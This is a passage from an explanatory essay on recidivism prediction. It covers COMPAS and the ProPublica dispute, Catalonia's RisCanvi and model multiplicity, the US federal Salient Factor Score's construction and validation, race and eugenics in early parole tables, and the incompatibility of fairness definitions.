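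One successful team used XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, each meant to correct the errors left by the ones before it. The team's own account, *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*, reports that many different models predicted almost equally well. It also describes how the team got around the contest's fairness measure, which penalized differences between Black and White parolees in how often a forecast wrongly marked them as high risk. The team adjusted its forecasts so that everybody counted as low risk, which made both error rates zero. A better measure would not have rewarded this.

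Short rules have also done well against commercial tools. In a 2018 paper by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, reported in Scientific American, untrained people forecast reoffending as well as COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use. A formula using only age and the number of past convictions was also about as accurate as COMPAS. Other researchers later challenged the comparison with untrained people.

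Ordinary prison records may contain much of the information useful for predicting recidivism. In *Understanding and Predicting Recidivism in Latin America*, Anauati, Romero and colleagues (2026) found that data prisons already collect, but often don't use, can support reasonably accurate predictions.

The most useful recent comparison comes from Catalonia, Spain, where prisons have used a scoring tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Its 43 items include 20 fixed facts, such as age at first crime, and 23 that can change, such as education. An outside audit in 2024 recommended replacing its formula with CatBoost, another program that builds many small trees. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) compares CatBoost with a much simpler point score, in which each item adds a whole number of points. The point score is close to what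 Burgess used, except that a computer chooses the points.

CatBoost and a simpler point score were both trained on releases from 2010 to 2018 and tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019, who were followed for five years to see who went back to prison for a new crime. The models were compared on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of returners a model flagged and the share of non-returners it didn't. Flagging nobody gives 50%. On the training data, CatBoost scored 78.1% and the point score 75.8%. On the 2019 releases, they scored 70.7% and 70.0%. CatBoost's lead shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7, so most of the apparent benefit of the more complex model disappeared.

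Both new models did far better than RisCanvi, which had a balanced accuracy of 55.3% on the 2019 releases. Singh and Castillo had a dataset 17 times larger than RisCanvi's because they turned the legal definition of reoffending into a program that labeled outcomes automatically. Better outcome data therefore probably improved accuracy more than better mathematics did. The comparison is a little unfair to RisCanvi, though, because balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking, and RisCanvi flagged very few people.

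### Equally accurate models can disagree about a person

If many formulas are about equally accurate, someone has to choose between them, and the choice can change a prisoner's score. Suppose one formula gives three points for a first conviction before 18 and one point for a poor work record, and another does the reverse. Both rate anyone with three points or more as high risk. A man with an early conviction and a good work record is high risk under the first and low risk under the second, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

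*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined this problem in four American datasets on arrests and missed court dates, each covering 5,380 to 9,926 people. The baseline models misclassified 33% to 38% of people, and their error rates on test cases were within one percentage point of those on training cases, so there was almost no shrinkage. But good validation results cannot show which of several equally accurate models should score a person.

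Equally accurate models can disagree about many people. Two models that are each wrong about 35 people in 100 could agree about everyone, if they make the same mistakes, or disagree about 70, if their mistakes never overlap. Singh and Castillo worked out a formula for the lowest possible average agreement between pairs, given any number of models. For 78 models with that error rate, the formula gives about 54%.

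Singh and Castillo also found 78 point scores for Catalonia that were nearly equal in accuracy and in how evenly their errors fell on different groups. The points given to each item varied a lot, but two scores picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most of the disagreement was about people close to the cut-off. The scores disagreed less than earlier research on COMPAS data had suggested, possibly because Singh and Castillo accepted only models that met their fairness limits and in which signs of progress could never raise the score.

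TU Wien announced the study in November 2026. Castillo (2026) summed up its proposal in English as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk." Each prisoner would get the lowest score that any of the 78 models gave, so the system would flag a person only if all of them did. Singh argues in idw's *Im Zweifel für das geringere Risiko* (2026) that a higher score would be hard to justify if a person got it only because chance had picked one of several equally good models. According to the paper, prisoners usually cannot see how the scoring works and so cannot contest it, and the rule automatically gives them what a successful appeal would.

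The table shows how the rule did on the 2019 releases. The first row is calculated from the 29% who returned.

| Method | Non-returners wrongly flagged | Returners missed | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0% | 100% | about 71% |
| RisCanvi | 5.2% | 84.3% | 71.5% |
| CatBoost | 46.6% | 12.1% | 63.6% |
| One point score | 43.0% | 17.0% | 64.6% |
| Lowest of 78 point scores | 27.8% | 31.1% | 71.2% |

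The rule wrongly flags far fewer people than a single point score does, but it misses nearly twice as many who return to prison. Its balanced accuracy is 70.6%, about the same as CatBoost's and higher than that of averaging the models or picking one at random. None of the methods makes noticeably fewer errors than flagging nobody would, which was Ohlin and Duncan's complaint about the parole tables in 1949.

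Part of the rule's success may have little to do with disagreement between models, and a higher cut-off on one model might have had much the same effect. The single point score wrongly flagged 26% of non-returners in the training data and 43% in 2019, so it was overestimating risk on the later cases, and anything that lowered scores would have helped. Singh and Castillo partly accept this. For 2015 to 2018, their training data contained only people who had already returned to prison, because five years had not yet passed for the others.

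The rule also depends on how many models go into the pool. Adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it, so a prison service that searched longer for good models would flag fewer people, even if nobody's behavior had changed. Someone would have to fix the size of the pool in advance, and that would mean deciding how to weigh public safety against prisoners' liberty.

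## Why did the US federal parole score last for decades?

In the early 1970s the US Board of Parole chose a simple count over the more complex methods, and the resulting Salient Factor Score was still in federal rules in 2026. It adds up facts from a prisoner's file much as Burgess did, but it began with nine items instead of 21. Accounts date it to either 1972 or 1973 because the Board ran a pilot first. *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005) puts the pilot in 1972 and the adoption in October 1973. Examiners across the country began using a revised version on November 1, 1973, the best date for its start as a working instrument.

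### How the Board chose nine items

In *Parole Decision-Making* (1974), Peter Hoffman, the Board's director of research, and James Beck, his research assistant, describe how they built the score. Their construction sample was 902 people who left federal prisons in the first half of 1970, some on parole and some without it, and they followed everyone for two years. A person counted as a failure if they received a new sentence of at least 60 days, went back to prison for breaking the rules of release, or absconded.

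The equal follow-up improved on Illinois, where parole lasted longer for some men than for others. But people who had served their full terms had no release rules to break, so parolees had more ways to fail. Hoffman and Beck knew this and thought ignoring rule violations would be worse.

The researchers compared 66 candidate items with the outcomes and kept those whose link with success would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If none of the 66 were linked with success, about three would still be expected to pass that test. Most of the final nine passed a much stricter test. The weakest of the nine was schooling. Among people who had finished high school, 72.8% succeeded, compared with 64.2% of the others.

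The researchers then removed some items that did predict failure. They left out arrests that had not led to a conviction because they thought it unfair to hold those against a prisoner. They also dropped escape history, which was too rare to be useful, and the longest job a person had held, which overlapped with recent employment. Leaving out arrests probably reduced accuracy somewhat. When Maxfield and colleagues at the US Sentencing Commission later added an item to that agency's criminal history score that separated people with no earlier arrests from everyone else, the score's AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.72.

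Seven of the nine items were worth one point and two were worth up to two points. Hoffman and Beck chose this method partly because a 1971 British comparison had found that simple counts predicted new cases as well as more elaborate formulas. They also wanted examiners to be able to add up the score quickly and without mistakes.

### From a score to a release date

An invented prisoner shows how the score worked. He is 24 and in prison for selling a handgun.

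| Item | His record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier convictions (0–2 points) | Two | 1 |
| Earlier times locked up (0–2 points) | Once, for six months | 1 |
| First locked up at 18 or older | At 19 | 1 |
| Current offense did not involve auto theft | It did not | 1 |
| No revoked parole or new offense on parole | None | 1 |
| No dependence on heroin, cocaine or barbiturates | None | 1 |
| Finished high school | Left at 16 | 0 |
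| Worked or studied for six of the last 24 months | Worked for eight | 1 |
| Plans to live with spouse or children | Will live with his sister | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7 of 11** |

The Board grouped the scores into four categories: poor (0 to 3), fair (4 or 5), good (6 to 8) and very good (9 to 11). An examiner looked up the category in a grid with four columns for risk and six rows for the severity of the offense. Each cell gave the usual range of months in prison before release, assuming good conduct. The Board's revised rules, which Jackson (1975) sent to federal judges in *United States Board of Parole Statement of General Policy on Parole Procedures*, put the sale of a single ordinary gun in the moderate row. If the cell for a moderate offense and a good risk gave 16 to 20 months, a prisoner in that cell who behaved well could expect to be released within that range.

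Examiners had some discretion under the grid. They could choose a date outside the range if they gave written reasons and another examiner approved. They could also replace the score with their own judgment of the risk if they gave written reasons.

If the same man had finished school and were going home to a wife, he would have 9 points and move to the very good column. Assuming a range of 12 to 16 months there, he would leave about four months earlier for reasons unrelated to crime.

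After a court ruled in 1974 that the Board had to invite public comment on its rules, several people objected that the family item discriminated against unmarried people. The Board replied that the item was a strong predictor and that a prisoner needed only 9 of the 11 points to reach the best category. A single man without children could still reach that category, but he could lose only one other point, while a man returning to his family could lose two.

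### The revisions

The Board made small changes in 1975. It removed cocaine and barbiturates from the drug item because dependence on them predicted failure less reliably than dependence on heroin, and it clarified that a diploma earned during the current sentence did not count. Larger revisions followed in April 1977, August 1981 and 1998, after the Board had become the US Parole Commission.

| Item | 1973 | 1977 | 1981 | 1998 |
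|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier convictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier times locked up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Violated parole or similar supervision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age when first locked up | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Auto theft (and bad checks from 1977) | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Heroin or other opiate dependence | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Recent work or study | Yes | Yes | – | – |
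| High school diploma | Yes | – | – | – |
| Living with spouse or children | Yes | – | – | – |
| Age at the current offense | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Recent period without being locked up | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Extra point for offenders aged 41 or older | – | – | – | Yes |

*Salient Factor Score* (Hoffman and Adelberg, 1980) describes the seven items in the 1977 version, and the State of Connecticut lists the six in the 1981 version. Each revision removed items about a person's life outside crime, until age was the only one left. Weak prediction may explain why the diploma item was dropped, but it can't explain why the family item was. In the 1970 sample, 82.5% of people who planned to live with a spouse or children succeeded, compared with 62.9% of the others. Objections about fairness were probably a bigger reason for dropping the family item.

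The 1998 version gave age much more weight. The hypothetical prisoner would score 6 out of 10, assuming he was not under supervision when he sold the gun. A 42-year-old man with an equally recent record would score 8.

### What the validations found

Hoffman and Beck first tested the nine-item score on 1,581 other people who left federal prisons in 1970.

| Category | Succeeded, 902 people in the construction sample | Succeeded, 1,581 other people |
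|---|---|---|
| Very good | 93.0% | 91.2% |
| Good | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| Fair | 60.8% | 68.4% |
| Poor | 49.8% | 55.4% |

The AUC, calculated from the counts at each score, was about 0.69 for the construction sample and 0.67 for the other people. The score therefore ranked the other people almost as well as the construction sample, but no better than Ohlin's 1940–1945 table ranked people.

The score also barely reduced prediction errors. Predicting success for all 1,581 people would have been wrong 454 times, and the best possible use of the score would have been wrong 452 times, because most people succeeded even in the poor category. This mattered less than it had in Illinois because the Board used the categories to decide how long people stayed in prison, so it did not have to predict that anyone would fail.

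The Board's researchers kept testing the score on later releases. In *Salient Factor Score Validation*, Hoffman and Beck (1976) applied it to people who left prison in 1972. With the 1971 releases, the researchers had 2,149 later cases for validation. They then tested it on 1,260 people who left in 1976, counting any new arrest or parole violation warrant within a year as a failure. The success rate at each score level was stable, and so was the measure of how well the score ranked people by risk. The 1976 sample was less representative, because it came only from certain cities and the researchers had not picked all of it at random.

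Researchers also varied the length of the follow-up. Hoffman and Beck (1985), in *Recidivism Among Released Federal Prisoners*, followed people for five years and counted only new prison sentences of more than a year as failures. The score still predicted who failed. According to Maxfield and colleagues, it became slightly more accurate as the follow-up grew from two years to five.

The last of these validations tested the 1981 version on large samples of people who left prison in 1970 to 1972, 1978 and 1987. The researchers followed everyone for three years using FBI arrest records. In 1994 the score's main developer concluded that it had kept its accuracy over the 17 years and could still separate prisoners by risk.

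### Did its accuracy really hold for 17 years?

The 17 years run from the first releases to the last, which is much longer than the 1981 version had been in use. That version did not exist when the first two groups left prison, and its designers already had the data from 1970 to 1972. Only the 1987 group, released six years after the version was adopted, shows how it worked on people released after its adoption. That is still a respectable test, with a longer gap than in most of the Illinois follow-ups.

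The conclusion is also mainly about ranking, not the failure rates in each category. The 1976 test is good evidence that those rates held for about six years. The finding that the score still separated risk groups in 1987 does not show that the rates held for 17 years.

The score had a small calibration error even at the start. If the failure rates in the construction sample had applied to the other 1,581 people who left prison in 1970, about 517 would have failed, but only 454 did. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in thirty.

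Errors of this kind could easily go unnoticed because the grid used categories, not percentages. If the failure rate among good risks rose from 21% to 30%, the invented prisoner's score sheet and the grid would look the same, and he would still get 16 to 20 months. The federal score could therefore stay in use with out-of-date rates, whereas the Illinois board read the rates directly and could be misled by them.

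The score's developers did most of the testing, which matters because they may have chosen tests that favored their own instrument without meaning to. Hoffman ran the research unit that built the score and wrote or co-wrote most of the published validations. He and Beck wrote in 1974 that Board members and examiners appeared well satisfied after more than 3,000 decisions, which is a sign of acceptance more than of accuracy. But the developers also reported how much accuracy the score lost on new cases, tried several definitions of failure and kept removing items from it.

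Outsiders reached similar conclusions. A National Academy of Sciences panel said in 1986 that the score's accuracy measures had been "very stable over several validation samples," although it was presumably relying on the developers' results. The Sentencing Commission's study is better evidence because its researchers collected their own data and their results favored another agency's instrument. Maxfield and colleagues applied the 1998 version to a sample of 6,062 US citizens sentenced in federal courts in fiscal year 1992 and followed them for two years. Failure meant a new conviction, an arrest with no recorded result, or revoked supervision. The score's AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the Commission's own criminal history score.

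The rise from 0.67 to 0.73 doesn't show that the score improved, because the items and the definition of failure were different. The 1992 sample also seems to have included people on probation, who may have been easier to tell apart from habitual offenders. The sample left out people with sentences longer than about seven years.

All these tests used people from the federal system, though researchers have also tried the score in Massachusetts, in Western Australia and on women.

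### Why it kept working

The score probably lasted mainly because of the items it used. Maxfield and colleagues found that earlier convictions and time locked up gave an AUC of 0.705 by themselves. Adding whether the person was under supervision and how recently he had been locked up raised it to 0.712, and adding age raised it to 0.731. Most of the score's ability to rank people therefore came from two counts that a clerk could take from a criminal record.

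Such counts may also keep their meaning longer than other facts do. Six months of work in two years means something different in a recession than in a boom, and the commission dropped that item in 1981. But the meaning of criminal history can drift too, as Ohlin's Illinois figures suggest. For example, if courts began convicting people more often, a given number of convictions would mean something different.

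Clear coding rules helped keep the scores consistent. The 1974 instructions required examiners to count concurrent sentences as one period in prison, to ignore minor traffic offenses and not to treat a foster home as a commitment. These rules are much easier to apply than Burgess's "social types." The U.S. Parole Commission began a separate manual with its *Salient factor scoring manual* (1977) and was still improving its instructions 25 years later (Federal Register, 2002). The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Salient Factor Score 98* notes that scoring needs no interview, so it depends less on the examiner's impression of the prisoner.

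Prisoners also checked their scores. Under the 1975 rules, they received a form before the hearing to give their version of the facts, and a sheet afterward showing each point given or withheld. They could appeal if they disagreed. This must have caught some points that were wrongly withheld, but few prisoners would have reported a point they did not deserve.

Maxfield and colleagues say that the commission revalidated and updated the score about every five years, which gave it a chance to drop items before they did much harm. The 1998 version still gave two of its ten points to the number of earlier commitments of more than 30 days. That item added no predictive value in their data, probably because another item already counted commitments.

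We cannot say how much each of these features contributed, because the commission adopted them together and did not keep a longer, unrevised score for comparison. Apart from its quality, the score also lasted because Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onward, which left the commission with a shrinking group of older cases and little reason to build a replacement.

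### The score in 2026

In July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still included the Salient Factor Score, apparently in its 1998 form. It directs the commission to use the score, with a separate table of points, to judge the risk of releasing prisoners sentenced under District of Columbia law. It also still includes the older federal grid, with eight levels of offense severity instead of six, and prisoners can still appeal because their score was calculated wrongly.

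The commission's own future has been less certain. The Washington Post's *U.S. parole board can't jail people because it doesn't legally exist* (2025) describes a lawsuit by public defenders, who argued that the commission had expired on September 30, 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. The judge declined to block the commission immediately. A funding law in November extended it to January 30, 2026, according to LegiList. The rules were still in the code in July, which suggests Congress extended the commission again. It now mainly supervises several thousand District residents who have already left prison, so it probably uses the score to decide on release much less often than it did in the 1970s.

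## Does a score work for groups and places it was not built on?

The federal validations followed people released later from the same prison system, where most prisoners were men. A score can pass such a test and still fail in another state, or for a group that made up little of the sample used to build it. Some early researchers dealt with differences between groups by including race or nationality as an item.

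### Tables that scored race

Burgess's 21 items included one on race and nationality and one on neighborhood. Stevenson and Cox report that his private notes sorted neighborhoods into nine categories, two of them for Black areas. In 1931 Burgess's research assistant, Clark Tibbitts, published a table for Pontiac prison that gave men white marks for favorable facts and black marks for unfavorable ones. A Black man got a black mark for his race and could get more for coming from a Black neighborhood or going back to one, so the table could penalize him several times for much the same fact.

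Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, distinguish two ways race can affect a score. Race has a direct effect if it is an item, and a proxy effect if the score uses facts correlated with race, such as criminal history. Tibbitts's table had both effects, so removing the race item would have left the proxy effect of the neighborhood marks.

Ferris Laune, the first prison actuary in Illinois, worked out ideas for new items with Nathan Leopold, who was serving a life sentence at Joliet for murder. One item was stupidity, which they proposed to judge against the average for a man's own race. A Black man would lose points only for very low intelligence, while a white man from a city would have to meet a higher standard. The proposal rested on crude beliefs about race, but the idea of different standards for different groups came back in the 2010s.

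The Gluecks left race and nationality out of their table. Stevenson and Cox suggest this may be because Massachusetts was 98.7% white in 1920, but add that Illinois was mostly white too, and its sociologists scored race anyway. The Gluecks were also Jewish and came from Eastern European families, which may have made them more alert to prejudice.

Illinois eventually dropped the race item for statistical reasons. Ohlin tested 27 items for the 1940–1945 table and kept 12. He rejected the others, including race and national origin, neighborhood and intelligence rating, because they failed his tests of reliability, strength and stability or overlapped with better items. Hakeem (1945), in *Glueck Method of Parole Prediction Applied to 1,861 Cases of Burglars*, found that nationality was also a weak predictor among white men paroled in Illinois. On his measure of association, the parents' birthplace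 had a value of 0.08, compared with 0.31 for the psychiatric prognosis, his strongest item.

These items therefore seem to have added little accuracy. Even without them, showing that the tables worked equally well for Black and white parolees would require comparing how often the two groups violated parole at the same score.

### Did eugenics shape the first scores?

Stevenson and Cox argue that eugenics, a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children, shaped the first scores through its ideas about crime. Eugenic criminologists thought that crime came mostly from people with inherited defects, many of whom would never reform. The indeterminate sentence let the state hold such people for decades, sometimes for a minor offense, which also kept them from having children. Parole boards then needed a way to tell the "normals" from the rest, which a score could provide.

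The argument is strong for some of the pioneers. Hornell Hart's father campaigned to confine "defective delinquents" in prison colonies, and Hart himself wrote that the children of weak-minded, diseased and criminal people "dilute and poison the race." The Gluecks wanted panels of experts instead of judges to decide sentences, with the power to hold dangerous people for life if necessary. They also recommended sterilizing some of the women they studied.

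The case is weaker for Burgess, whose table Illinois used. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and the 1924 textbook he wrote with Robert Park reprinted advice that "criminalistic" people should not marry one another. But most of his research traced crime to poverty, constant turnover of residents and ethnic friction in certain parts of a city. The textbook also notes that scholars were challenging explanations of crime based on either biological defects or economic inequality. The historian Morgan Shahan concluded that Burgess did not believe in born criminals.

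Stevenson and Cox reply that educated people in the 1920s easily combined social and hereditary explanations, and that Burgess left heredity to psychiatrists and psychologists because he was a sociologist. This is plausible and fits with items such as the intelligence rating. But a membership list they cite dates from 1956, almost thirty years after the table, and the textbook shows only which ideas he found acceptable. Burgess's rule scored a poor work record the same way whether it came from heredity or a recession.

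Stevenson and Cox worry that courts still label people as high risk, many of them from groups that eugenicists considered inferior, and lock them up for crimes they have not committed. They don't think a method is wrong just because it has a bad origin. Researchers can check whether the labels are accurate for a particular group by comparing them with what its members go on to do.

### Why Ohlin rejected a single table for every state

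A national prediction table would have saved each state the work of collecting its own data. The US Attorney General's survey of parole rejected the idea in 1939, and Ohlin agreed, because the states differed in whom they imprisoned and paroled, how long and how closely they supervised parolees, and how they calculated violation rates.

Differences like these can change the failure rate at a given score even if the parolees are alike. In Ohlin's 1940–1945 table, 29% of men with a score of zero violated parole, 16% for breaking parole rules and 13% for new crimes. A state whose officers ignored most rule-breaking might have recorded about half the Illinois rate.

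Boards also released people for different reasons. *History, Race, and Prediction* (Gross, 2008) cites a study of Alabama in which nearly twice as many Black prisoners as white ones received parole in 1940, because white employers wanted farm hands and servants. A man released because a farmer asked for him was probably not comparable to an Illinois parolee with the same score.

The same item could mean something different in another prison. Ohlin measured a family's interest in a prisoner mainly by counting letters from relatives. Of the men who received at least five a month, 5% violated parole, compared with 40% of those who received none. Illinois did not limit how many letters a man could receive. In a prison that did, few men could reach the best category, however devoted their families were. Other items depended on staff judgment. When Illinois staff reclassified a sample of men by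 "social type" a year later, the two classifications matched in only 83% of cases.

Ohlin still found that the items were linked to violation in much the same way in Illinois and in the other states with usable data. He therefore advised states to borrow the Illinois items and methods but calculate the rates from their own parolees. A state very similar to Illinois could start with the Illinois table and correct it as results came in, but he did not recommend this because nobody could know beforehand how far off the rates would be. He expected the ranking to carry over better than the rates, as it had over time within Illinois.

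### The Gluecks' methods on new samples

Hakeem's study of burglars in Illinois used the Gluecks' procedure of adding up violation rates. In his lowest-risk band, 9% of the men committed a new crime on parole, compared with 78% in the highest. But he had calculated the scores from these same men, using Illinois items, so the result shows only that other researchers could repeat the procedure. It does not show whether the Gluecks' own ranking or rates carried over to Illinois. Hakeem wrote that the next step was to try his table on new cases.

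A later project in New York tested one of the Gluecks' tables, which predicted juvenile delinquency, not parole violation. The Gluecks had built it from 500 delinquent and 500 other boys in Boston, aged 11 to 17, none of them Black. It scored five facts about family life, such as the mother's supervision and the father's discipline. From 1952 the New York City Youth Board applied it to boys entering first grade at two Bronx schools, most of whom were Black or Puerto Rican. *The Predictive Efficiency of the Glueck Social Prediction Table* (Voss, 1963) compared the predictions with the boys' records nine years later, when they were about 15.

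| | White | Black | Puerto Rican | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 53 | 131 | 37 | 221 |
| Became delinquent | 2 (4%) | 24 (18%) | 4 (11%) | 30 (14%) |
| Flagged as future delinquents | 9 | 50 | 11 | 70 |
| Flagged boys who became delinquent | 2 (22%) | 18 (36%) | 4 (36%) | 24 (34%) |
| Other boys wrongly flagged | 7 of 51 (14%) | 32 of 107 (30%) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 46 of 191 (24%) |

The table's ranking carried over fairly well. Of the boys it flagged, 34% became delinquent, compared with 4% of the others. But it overestimated the flagged boys' risk, putting it at 63.5% or higher for every one.

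The main reason was probably the base rate. Half the boys in the Boston sample were delinquent, compared with 14% in the Bronx. In the Bronx, the table caught 80% of future delinquents and wrongly flagged 24% of other boys. At those rates, 77% of the boys it flags would become delinquent if half of all boys did, but only about a third would if 14% of all boys did.

Some items also fit the new families poorly. The raters had first decided that a home without two parents could not get the best rating for family closeness. Voss cites an estimate that women headed 21% to 34% of Black families in large northern cities, so this rule would have raised many Black boys' scores, however close their families were.

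The figures for Black boys are partly estimated, because after five years the Youth Board had rescored everyone on shorter tables and published the results in that form. Voss assumed that the original table had flagged five of the 11 Black delinquents whom the shorter ones missed. The share of Black boys who stayed out of trouble but were wrongly flagged would be 35% if the original table had flagged none of the 11, and 24% if it had flagged all of them. Both are well above the 14% for white boys, although that 14% is based on only seven mistakes.

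### The Salient Factor Score outside the federal prisons

In *Salient Factor Scores*, Leclair, Metzler and Landolfi (1980) used the federal method to build a new score for Massachusetts. They built it from people who left the state's prisons in 1975 and tested it on those who left in 1976. The correlations with the outcomes were very low, so the ranking barely held up even one year later in the same state. Most people fell in the middle category, and with ranking this weak, a parole board would have learned little more from the category rates than from the state's average. The researchers blamed the weak results partly on missing and inaccurate data, and thought the scores were easier to justify for people at the two extremes.

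Western Australia provided a truer test of transfer, because researchers there applied the 1981 federal score unchanged to 360 completed parole files. They checked how well it separated people who finished parole from people whose parole was canceled, and concluded that it could be useful. The ranking therefore seems to have carried over to some extent. But the American failure rates were based on outcomes other than canceled parole, so a board in Perth would have needed new rates.

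A single result for all 360 people also cannot show whether the score worked for Aboriginal prisoners, who make up a large share of prisoners in Western Australia. A score can rank people reasonably well across a whole group but badly within one part of it.

### Women and Indigenous people

Early samples included so few women that researchers often left them out. In 1977, researchers comparing scoring methods in federal prisons had follow-up data on 1,686 people and removed all 92 women. This was a reasonable way to get a cleaner sample, but the results apply only to men.

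When researchers did study women and girls, the records they used often weren't comparable with those for men and boys. Stevenson and Cox describe a 1935 study of an Illinois training school where nine-tenths of the girls were held for sexual misconduct, including cases that would now count as rape. The number of past offenses in those records could not mean the same thing for girls as for boys. The Gluecks built a separate table for women, with items such as economic responsibility and steady employment, but they wanted to use it partly to decide which women to lock up for life.

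Peter Hoffman, who helped build the Salient Factor Score, tested it on women leaving federal prisons in 1982 and found that it separated them into groups with different failure rates. This is good evidence that the score can rank women by risk, but women generally reoffend less often than men with similar records, so rates calculated mostly from men are likely to be too high for them. In data from Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of 7 out of 10 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men with that score, so a court that reads a 7 the same way for both overestimates the women's risk.

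The best evidence on Indigenous people concerns the Level of Service Inventory, a scoring tool that covers criminal record, work, family and attitudes. Gross writes that its revised version was the most popular tool in American parole, used in eight states, and was also used in parts of Canada and Britain. In 2014 Holly Wilson and Leticia Gutierrez combined earlier studies of the tool and found that it predicted reoffending by Indigenous people in Canada, but less accurately than it did for others. Indigenous people with low scores also reoffended more often than other people with low scores, so the tool underestimated their risk, whereas scores had overestimated the risk for women. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service had not done enough to check that its tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

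### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores people from 1 to 10, and some American courts use it when deciding on bail and sentences. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of people scored in Broward County. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
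|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the third and fourth rows. The third row is the false-positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom a score wrongly flags. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a score of 5 or more as white defendants who did not reoffend.

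Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, emphasized the last row. Among people with a high score, about the same share of each group reoffended, so a high score meant roughly the same risk regardless of race. Northpointe argued that this was the right test because a judge sees the score and has to decide what it means.

Both sides calculated correctly, apart from one mistake in ProPublica's data. ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for a full two years, but only if they had not reoffended. The economist Matias Barenstein later showed that this made reoffending look more common than it was in both groups but hardly changed the false-positive rates.

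The same pattern had appeared among the Bronx boys half a century earlier. The Gluecks' table wrongly flagged Black boys about twice as often as white boys, yet the Black boys it flagged were at least as likely to become delinquent as the white boys it flagged. Voss, who did not treat this as a question of fairness, found that the table made no fewer errors than calling every boy a non-delinquent.

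### Why a score cannot satisfy both sides

*Reprogramming Fairness* argues that the two definitions of fairness in this dispute are incompatible, and an invented example shows why. A score rates people in two groups as high or low. In both groups, 60% of people rated high and 20% of people rated low reoffend, so a rating means the same thing for everyone. The groups differ only in how many people get each rating.

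| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High scores | 500 (300 reoffend) | 250 (150 reoffend) |
| Low scores | 500 (100 reoffend) | 750 (150 reoffend) |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Reoffenders missed | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The error rates differ widely even though both groups were treated the same. In each group, 40% of people with high scores don't reoffend. Group A has more people with high scores, so it has more people who are wrongly flagged. Because it also has fewer non-reoffenders, a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

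Suppose a court requires the same error rates for both groups. In Group B the score would have to flag 75% of the 300 reoffenders (225 people) and wrongly flag a third of the 700 others (about 233). Only 49% of the flagged people in Group B would then reoffend, compared with 60% in Group A, so a high score would no longer indicate the same risk in both groups.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova put the general rule into a formula in 2017. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *c* the share of reoffenders the score catches. Then:

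false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c*

For Group A this gives 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.75, or 33%. If two groups have the same *v* and the same *c*, only *p* can differ, so different base rates must produce different false-positive rates. The exceptions are a score that never flags anyone wrongly (*v* = 1) and a score that catches nobody, such as the adjusted forecasts in the 2021 contest.

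A court can narrow the gap in false-positive rates by using different cut-offs for different groups. *Reprogramming Fairness* proposes a race-conscious framework of this kind, modeled on affirmative action. Critics can object that two people with the same estimated risk would then be treated differently because of their race. Supporters can answer that under a single cut-off, people in one group who would not have reoffended are more likely to be wrongly labeled high-risk. Statisticians can measure both harms, but deciding which is worse is a value judgment.

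The harm a score can do also depends on its purpose. Mayson accepts that statistical prediction is often more accurate than human judgment but warns that it can worsen social inequality. Stevenson and Cox cite her argument that this would be much less of a concern if scores were used to offer people help. A boy in the Bronx who was wrongly flagged might have been given treatment he did not need, but a wrongly flagged prisoner may lose years of freedom.

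The conflict is also a matter of degree, because the rule forbids exact equality but allows small gaps, which shrink as the base rates get closer. Singh and Castillo's 78 point-based scores for Catalonia, for example, all met limits on how unequal their errors could be across groups. Such limits are easier to meet when designers have many good scores to choose from.

### Criminal history and race

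Harcourt (2010) argues in *Risk as a Proxy for Race* that using risk scores to shorten prison terms would make racial disparities much worse. The scores rely heavily on past convictions and prison terms, and Black Americans have more of both on average.

Evidence from the risk score that federal probation officers use supports part of his argument. Black people under federal supervision scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than white people, though most of the two distributions overlapped. Criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference. But Black and white people with the same score had essentially the same probability of a new arrest, so the score passed the test that Northpointe preferred.

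That study concluded that criminal history was not a stand-in for race but the link between race and later arrests. This is compatible with Harcourt's worry, because a score can predict arrests equally accurately for both groups and still lead a prison system to hold a larger share of one group for longer. Annual checks of the federal prisons' own score have also shown racial differences.

### What a new arrest can and cannot measure

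These comparisons all depend on official records of new offenses, which depend partly on where the police look. Suppose that 1,000 people leave prison in each of two groups, and 300 in each commit a new crime. The police patrol the first group's neighborhoods heavily and arrest half of its offenders, but they arrest only a quarter of the second group's. The recorded rates are 15% and 7.5%, although the true rate in both groups is 30%.

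A score built on these records would rate the first group as twice as risky. A researcher who then checked it against later arrests under the same policing would find it well calibrated for both groups. This check would show that the score predicts arrests, but it would not reveal that the score is wrong about crime.

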